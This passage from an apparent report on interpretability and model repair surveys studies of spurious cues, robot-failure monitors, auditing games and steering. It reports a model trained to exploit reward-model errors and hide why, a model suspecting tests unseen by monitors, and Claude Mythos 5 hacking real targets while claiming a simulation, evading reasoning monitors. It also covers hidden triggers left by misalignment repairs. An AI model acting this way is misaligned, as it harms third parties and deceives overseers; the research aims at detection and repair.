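The method found hundreds of unexpected latents across the models. Some reflected artefacts in the dataset, and others came from words with several meanings, compound nouns or text visible in the picture. A caption such as "cabbage butterfly" might match pictures of cabbages. Larger versions of CLIP had these problems too. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings relied more on a dataset's spurious cues than CLIP did when matching pictures to captions. A developer who adapts CLIP to a small set of medical images can therefore introduce a fault that the original model didn't have.

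Written words can mislead CLIP because it learned from captions both to recognise objects and to read. Given a picture of a cat with "Goose" written on it, CLIP may label it "goose". *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by adjusting SAE latents. It also describes an earlier remedy, Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token before the class name in the caption. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the components responsible for CLIP's sensitivity to text, without retraining the model.

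Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that process written text in images. They learned a separate set of sparse latents for each head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers, then scored the heads in two ways. The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a latent are to one another. Pictures that activate a latent for mallards mostly look alike, while those that activate a latent for a written word may have only the word in common, so heads that process text tend to score low. For the text attribution score, they added text to pictures and measured how much of a latent's activation came from the patches containing the text. The two scores largely agreed in the late layers.

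To test whether these heads caused the errors, Liu and colleagues stopped them from passing information from the image patches to the position CLIP uses for its final answer. The table shows how accurately CLIP names objects, averaged over five versions of the model. Disentangling, RTA-100 and PAINT are sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT |
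|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 67.8% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 63.7% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 82.4% | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 75.8% | 70.8% | 71.6% |

Suppressing the heads clearly helps, although the lead over Dyslexify is small on PAINT, where Dyslexify reports 72.2% with more data. The largest model also loses 2.9 points on ordinary pictures, which the average doesn't show. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong.

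Whether text in an image is a spurious cue depends on the task. The retailer's model may need to read a serial number or a note that says "left side broken". Object-naming tests don't measure how much the repair harms reading, and the version of the repair that acts only on strong outputs would tend to suppress the reading heads when there is text to read.

### Predicting robot failures

Robot policies built on vision-language models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Two studies from late 2026 examined whether sparse latents can predict or explain their failures. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran the open policy OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of runs. They trained simple classifiers to predict failure from either raw activations or SAE latents, both averaged over 40 time steps. On held-out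 runs, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with latents.

A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulation from saved moments and measured how often the policy then succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy's estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less. Before that point, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.71 for latents and 0.65 for raw activations, with widely overlapping error margins. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures.

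The predictor may rely on a spurious cue. OpenVLA completed 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a classifier could do better than chance just by recognising the task. The study's accuracy baseline, which always predicts the more common outcome at each time step, doesn't rule this out. Some latents do seem to track failure across tasks. Of the 30 attempts that most activated one of them, 29 failed, across four tasks, and it was typically active when the robot had stalled near an object. Automatic descriptions of 12 such latents identified matching video clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. The researchers didn't change the latents to see whether they caused the failures.

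Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that predict a robot's movements also cause them, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They named latents from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it remained accurate on new attempts. In OpenVLA, forcing a latent to stay active moved the arm in the way its name described for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In another policy, π0.5, a latent that accurately predicted movement in one direction made the arm move the opposite way when activated.

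Their monitor compares the named latents with their usual pattern in successful attempts. These are the results for π0.5, with a monitor that uses all the raw activations as the baseline:

| Measure | Named latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures caught, simulation | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms, simulation | 3% | 6% |
| AUROC, real robot with stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
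| AUROC, real robot with cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These simulation scores are much higher than those of Rogers and colleagues, partly because the monitor has an easier task. It usually flagged failures about 10 steps after they began, rather than before they became inevitable. On the real robot, operators stopped failing attempts within about two seconds, so the monitor had little to detect, and the results were consistent with chance.

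The main advantage of named latents should be that they help explain failures. If a gripper closes too early, the error may be in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing of the grasp. The video looks the same in both cases, but the latents could distinguish them. But when a language model was given the monitor's record, it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts. So far, sparse latents have detected robot failures about as well as raw activations, but the explanations based on them have often been wrong.

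### How images differ from text

Some tests are easier with images than with text because an investigator can often remove a visual cue without changing the right answer. A picture of a horse still shows a horse after the investigator cuts out a tag, but deleting a customer's claim about a returns policy changes what a good reply would be. The investigator can also paste the cue into an unrelated picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the sports car. Because CLIP-type models compare pictures with words, software can label thousands of components without a person looking at each one.

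Spurious cues are harder to find in images than in text. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a text search, but nobody can search photographs for an unknown tag. Words also have clear boundaries, while blur, tint and padding can spread over many pixels that mean nothing individually. Automatic labels can't capture features that the labeling model fails to recognize. CLIP often gets orientation wrong, so SemanticLens, which relies on it, might give no useful label to a neuron that responds to headphones facing left.

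Editing a picture can also introduce new cues. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their pasted triggers so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to detect sharp edges. The retailer's engineers can avoid editing by photographing the same undamaged headphones twice under the same light, once on the blue mat and once on a bare table.

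## Whether internal tools find causes that transcripts miss

Engineers can test a suspected cause without looking inside the model, for example by photographing the same headphones on a blue mat and on a bare table. Internal tools take more work, so they are worth using only if they lead to better diagnoses than transcripts and a few such tests. Researchers measure this by comparing the success of an investigator who has an internal tool with that of one who sees only the model's inputs and outputs (the transcript-only baseline). The difference is the tool's uplift.

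The argument for expecting uplift has four premises:

- A model's outputs and written reasoning omit some of what caused its behaviour.
- The model's activations contain some of what is missing.
- Current tools can extract it.
- What they extract improves the diagnosis.

All four claims can be true and the tool may still improve few diagnoses. Suppose transcripts omit the cause of 60 bugs in 100, the activations contain it for 45 of those 60, and a tool extracts it for 20 of those 45. If the investigator would have found 16 of those 20 causes without the tool, it improves four diagnoses in 100. If it also gives false leads that spoil four others, the net benefit is zero.

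### What written reasoning leaves out

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's bad behaviour, and the reasons for it, from what the model writes. Readers can miss the real cause when the written reasoning omits it or supports a false one.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's reasoning left out influences on its replies to ordinary requests. One user asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies and reasoned that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. Another user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies, and in 27 of the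 30 its reasoning didn't mention how to portray him. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking version appeared in only 3 replies.

These cases support the premise that a model's written reasoning can omit causes of its behavior. But editing the prompts revealed both causes, so an omission alone doesn't show that an investigator needs an internal tool.

False reasoning in a transcript can mislead both monitors and people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later ran monitors that read a model's reasoning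 for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company had made a similar mistake in July, when it told the public that the models seemed to have believed they were attacking simulated targets. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

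Anthropic also warns that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. In its own tests, however, its newest models had the lowest rates of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. This doesn't show that their reasoning has become more complete, because a model can leave out a cause without arguing for a false one.

### What activations add

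Activations can add information about the model, such as what it inferred from the text, but they contain no facts about the conversation that the transcript lacks, because the model computes them from the transcript. The experiments with secret words are clear evidence that activations can add information about the model, because copies of a model with different secrets had different activations on the same prompt.

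Someone investigating a deployed model is more likely to want to know whether it suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and described the activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They marked a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were marked as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

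Checking 50 descriptions makes false alarms much more likely. If each description has a probability $p$ of being wrongly marked, and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly marking a response is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

If the false alarm rate on single descriptions were $p = 0.03$, the grader would mark 78% of ordinary responses. In a control set of 50 real coding sessions, it marked 2, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. If 4% is the true rate, false alarms on single descriptions occur at most about once in 1,200. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so results just above 5% are weak evidence.

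The tool also missed suspicions that the model had written down. In a safety test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, its written responses mentioned being tested more often than the NLA descriptions did. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. The lack of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that the model had none.

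### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. Its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide why it did so.

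Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams. Three discovered its objective, and the fourth had only an ordinary customer's access. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result shows the value of full access to a model, but not of interpretability in particular. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a later study by Bricken and colleagues found that automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may have mainly helped the auditors search for incriminating text.

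Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage by training an SAE and an NLA on general text, then giving them to an automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model errors. With the NLA, it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The NLA also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in either setting. It had latents for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

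In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions such as "known reward model biases". The NLA improved the auditor's results by helping it recognise what the habits had in common, which no single transcript shows. The auditor didn't find significantly more of the 47 habits with the NLA than without it.

This is the strongest evidence for internal tools, but some features of the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers started its training from the flawed model, so it may have learned about the Oxford study from that model's weights instead of reading it in the activations. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what is hidden in a model, but it does matter for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate. The researchers also revised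 the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the earlier rules gave too little. Auditors that could search only the pretraining documents gained nothing from the NLA.

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, extends the auditing game to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Internal tools sometimes helped their automated investigator, but it did best with a tool that used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Some tools that gave good evidence when tested alone didn't help the investigator reach the right answer. Models were easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour using synthetic documents rather than example conversations.

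### The counterfactual study

Karvonen and colleagues tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and generated 30 replies to each. A language model picked out unexpected behaviour, and an agent investigated it by trying 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurred after each one.

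For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the parameter names caused the mistake.

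The researchers turned these edits into claims that a particular change to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and discarded the claims in between. A second language model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The baseline predictor saw only the transcript. The others could also use an internal tool up to five times, either to question an activation oracle or to read NLA descriptions or labelled SAE latents at tokens they chose.

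These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 as predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. It also didn't help to allow more consultations, examine more tokens, or have another model spend a night improving the instructions. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token made no difference.

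The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended a small model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its answer if told the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. Gemma's answer did not change. This looks like a representation fault, and the descriptions made the prediction more accurate.

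In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. The predictor that saw the NLA descriptions concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, because the descriptions mentioned them. Gemma had actually copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The predictor that saw only the transcript had correctly identified where the name came from.

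Overall, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. The NLA mostly made predictors more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

### Why the descriptions rarely state a cause

Each claim relates a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always contained both, but seldom contained a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for three of them, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions of every token, instead of just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

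Weaker clues were common. A judge found at least one NLA description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If an investigator starts with a 50% belief in a claim, finding such a clue should raise it to

$$\frac{0.47}{0.47 + 0.30} \approx 61\%$$

The clues add little because the transcript already contains much the same information. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by just 0.001. The activations may contain the causal relationship in a form that these tools don't extract, or an investigator may have to trace it through the model's weights. The study didn't test attribution graphs, which are designed to trace such relationships.

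The researchers also excluded steering and patching, because intervening on a model comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. The results therefore apply only to methods that read activations. The researchers deliberately chose behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could explain. Internal tools might do better where no such edit exists, but their failure on these easier cases is discouraging.

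Questioning the model doesn't seem to reveal the causes that transcripts miss. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the measured effects of edits to its own prompts, it became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting the effects of new edits. But Llama-3.1-8B did just as well after training on the same data about Qwen, so there was no evidence that Qwen was using information about its own internal state.

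### Planted flaws and ordinary behaviour

The auditing games and the counterfactual study had different results partly because they tested different tasks. An auditor has to find what is wrong with a model, while a predictor in the counterfactual study already knows what the model did and has to say whether one particular change would have prevented it.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often leaves unusual content in a model's activations. If the word "gold" is active at the start of a reply to a question about the weather, that is a good clue, because nothing in the conversation explains it. The cause of ordinary behaviour, by contrast, is usually something in the prompt. Gemma's activations on `randomNum(max, min)` should contain the ideas of a maximum and a minimum whether or not those names cause the mistake, so the investigator has to find out which of many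 expected ideas mattered.

A third group of bugs comes from habits, such as OpenAI's goblins, that training has spread across many situations. The retailer's bug probably belongs in this group. The model's recent fine-tuning was narrow, which should make the change easier to find, but a lack of disputes in the transcripts is unlikely to show up as an out-of-place word. A tool's success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that it would explain the retailer's bug.

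### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. UK AISI reported that in 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

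Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that, in August, the institute's researchers weren't sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had thought the scenario was fictional. Internal tools seem a natural way to investigate this central question, since the model's own account is unreliable.

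UK AISI investigated the attacks by studying the model's behaviour instead. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the evaluation in a simulation, examined the model's actions and reasoning, and asked it about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Those answers make its stated belief that the targets were simulated a doubtful explanation for the attacks. They don't establish what it believed, since it may have reasoned differently during the task.

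Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training could have improved, or the models could have recognised the tests.

Anthropic's assessment of the four other incidents shows more clearly what internal evidence can add, because one of them involved the same model and much the same question. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the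 model the results of single actions, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model had misread it during the task.

The analysis of activations added little to this. It "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements might not match its internal state, or might be more confident than that state justified. The restart experiments are consistent with this and are stronger evidence, because they changed what the model saw and measured what it did next. Neither the analysis nor the experiments revealed a cause in training, and Anthropic could not identify a single one.

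Internal tools could be more useful for the disagreement about whether newer models behave better because they recognise a test. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Editing the prompt to say the situation is real can't fully settle the question, since a model may not believe it. Investigators could instead steer the newer models away from representing a test and see whether harmful actions become more common. As a control, they would need to repeat the steering with unrelated directions of the same size.

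### The pragmatic position and the reply to it

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting from a problem that matters, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and comparing methods by their results on that task. Researchers should try the simplest method first and turn to complicated tools only when simple ones fail. Under this approach, an internal method such as a probe may well be the simplest thing that works, but researchers shouldn't assume that a more detailed picture of a model must be more useful.

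The best argument for this position is that investigators have to check internal evidence with an experiment anyway. If a description suggests that parameter names misled Gemma, they can test this by renaming the parameters. An investigator who thinks of that test without the description gets the same answer sooner. The prompt-edit investigations also cost Karvonen and colleagues about $2 each in fees for the investigating model, far less than training an NLA.

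Defenders of internal tools usually reply that somebody has to think of the right test. They see the tools as most useful for generating hypotheses, even if many of them are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They traced the problem to mismatched training data after noticing that the model fixated early on the user's native language, and they found it hard to imagine what question would have led them to that fixation.

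Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four of the NLA paper's own cases. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training had ended before the paper came out, and asked for five possible causes. The table shows how many of ten attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses:

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | 10 | 6 |
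| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 8 | 10 |
| Repeatedly writing a wrong answer | 10 | 10 |

So a language model could have suggested all four causes without any internal evidence. The researchers expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right cause of an unexpected behaviour. Choosing among the guesses is harder, and the tools did not improve that choice in the researchers' main study.

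The test slightly favours guessing, because the people who described the behaviours already knew the causes and may have included the details that mattered. The sample is also small, with only four published successes. And even if a list of five guesses includes the right one, an investigator still doesn't know which to pursue. This is a minor problem when a prompt edit can test each guess for a few cents, but a much bigger one when testing a guess means retraining the model.

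The reply is stronger when nobody has noticed a behaviour yet. A language model can't suggest causes for a complaint that no one has made, but software can scan the descriptions of many activations for something out of place. Karvonen and colleagues accept this use, as well as the search for hidden flaws in fine-tuned models. Internal tools may also be the only option for questions that can't be tested cleanly by editing the prompt, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test without saying so. It is also hardest to check whether the tool is right on those questions.

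The retailer's engineers can measure how much the NLA helps with their own bug. Before running any internal tool, they would give a language model the complaints and a summary of the update, ask for ten possible causes, and save the list. One engineer would then investigate using only transcripts and prompt edits, while another would also use the NLA. If the NLA leads to a cause that isn't on the list and holds up when tested, it was worth using. If it only makes one of the ten causes sound more convincing, the engineers still have to run a test they could have run at the start.

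## Repairing a deployed model and checking the repair

A repair can make a bad output rarer without removing whatever produces it. When OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to a model's prompt, the habit of mentioning them stayed in the weights, and anyone running the model without that prompt would probably have seen it again. Ordinary tests often don't show whether a repair removed the cause or only suppressed the symptom, because the failure rate falls either way.

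A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble the data that caused the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test questions. When a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

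A rate that low is easy to miss. If failures are independent, a test with 400 prompts would show no failures 19% of the time, and an investigator would need about 730 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Mixing good data into the bad data hid a much larger fault. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Engineers should therefore test a repaired model on inputs that resemble the data that caused the fault, as well as on the original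 complaints.

### Five repairs compared

Whether a repair fixes a bug is evidence about its cause. The times below are rough and assume the engineers already have a test for the bug.

| Repair | Time | Main risk | What success shows about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes to hours | Other behaviour shifts too | The prompt affects the behaviour, but the fault may be in the weights |
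| Filter the output | Hours to days | The filter blocks good replies or misses new wordings | Almost nothing |
| Steer or ablate at run time | Hours, once someone has found a direction | Many other behaviours change | The direction can influence the behaviour |
| Fine-tune further | Hours to days | The fault survives in contexts nobody tested | More training can suppress the behaviour |
| Correct the data and retrain | Days to weeks | The new data introduce other changes | The old data caused the fault, if a control run on them reproduces it |

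The faster repairs generally reveal less about the cause. They can still be the right first response, because customers shouldn't have to wait for a diagnosis. For example, the retailer could block any reply that states a return limit other than 30 days. The filter would catch "60 days" but miss "yes, you're still within the limit".

### What else steering changes

Developers can apply steering without retraining, but it usually changes other behaviours besides the intended one. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the replies for 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 points for steering in random directions.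 Much of the pattern in these changes was a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies.

The side effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering would affect later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the side effects that their method flagged as major, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time.

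Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on the damage before choosing the steering strength. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy. For each benchmark $k$ of general ability, let $\Delta A_k$ be the change in accuracy and $\text{LCB}$ the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A strength was acceptable if

$$\min_k \text{LCB}(\Delta A_k) \ge -\varepsilon$$

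where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. Raj chose the most effective acceptable strength and then tested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did, and with 5 points, 76.8%.

Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise. Suppose that steering does no real harm but changes whether 3% of answers are correct, in either direction equally often. On 1,500 questions, the confidence interval would extend about 0.9 points below the measured change, so a harmless setting would often fail by chance. Some settings that passed all three benchmarks also damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover, so passing doesn't prove that a setting is safe.

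### Repairing a model with more training

A small amount of good data can greatly improve a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But after further training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from an unrelated subject seems to suppress the broad misalignment but remove less of the specific bad behavior the model was trained on.

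Wang and colleagues didn't report testing their repaired models with a prompt that resembled the insecure-code data, so these results may not conflict with the misalignment that survived 10,000 chat replies. Dubiński and colleagues also used general chat and instruction data rather than secure code. The obvious next experiment is to repair a model with secure code and then test it with the Python prompt.

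Sometimes the training procedure needs correcting more than the data do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid much of the misalignment. The researchers couldn't access versions of GPT-4o saved during training, so they instead reduced the learning rate, the size of each training step, to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task, and it didn't require looking inside the model.

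The stage of training that a repair targets also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual features in misaligned open models and brought their misalignment close to its original rate. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for likely sources of those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on filtered data and one with extra material about alignment. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers didn't remove villains in general, so pretraining on fewer stories about them might still help, but correcting the bad advice is a much more direct repair.

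### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

Developers may want to keep most of what a dataset teaches but prevent one lesson. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept. Training replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layers with

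$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and the concept has the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation contains 2 units of the concept. Subtracting them leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the concept. Strengthening the concept at that layer no longer improves the model's training score, so the model is less likely to learn it. The projection is used only during training, so the deployed model runs normally.

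A weaker version penalizes the model for using the concept instead of removing the concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two studies in which training got around such penalties, in one case by representing the trait along other directions. In its own experiments, which removed the directions completely, the misalignment had not returned after a second pass through the data.

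*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several alternatives in nine experiments. Each dataset taught one desirable and one undesirable trait. One contained reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the misalignment. On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between the two traits than two methods that supply the undesirable trait artificially during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce it. Preventative steering supplies the trait with a steering vector, and inoculation prompting uses an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer removes the vector or instruction before deployment. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals were wide and Riché and colleagues were proposing a competing method.

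Inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same unusual format as those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100% in those seven, and even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the persona.

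### Who can make which repair

A customer who reaches a model only through an API can change the prompt, filter the output and switch to another version. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, which Dubiński and colleagues used to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the customer usually can't read activations or steer the model. A team running an open-weight model can do all of this and also compare the model with its base version. The team can't correct the original training data unless the developer has published it.

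Tracing a fault to its origin and repeating the training without it requires the training data, the reward and the intermediate versions of the model. Usually only the developer has these, but Ai2, a research institute, publishes them for its Olmo models. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used them to investigate why preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs of replies in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance, then tested changes to those data. Using the same method, it also found that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which nobody had thought to test for.

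Several tools for open-weight models are free to download. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, also hosts versions that need no programming or special hardware.

| Tool | What it provides | Models | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs and edits to latents | Open models up to 14 billion weights, including Gemma-2-2B | One graphics processor, or a free online notebook for small models |
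| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Descriptions of activations in words | Four open models | Hundreds of generated tokens per activation |
| J++ lens | Words related to what each layer represents | Qwen3.6-27B | One matrix multiplication per activation read |

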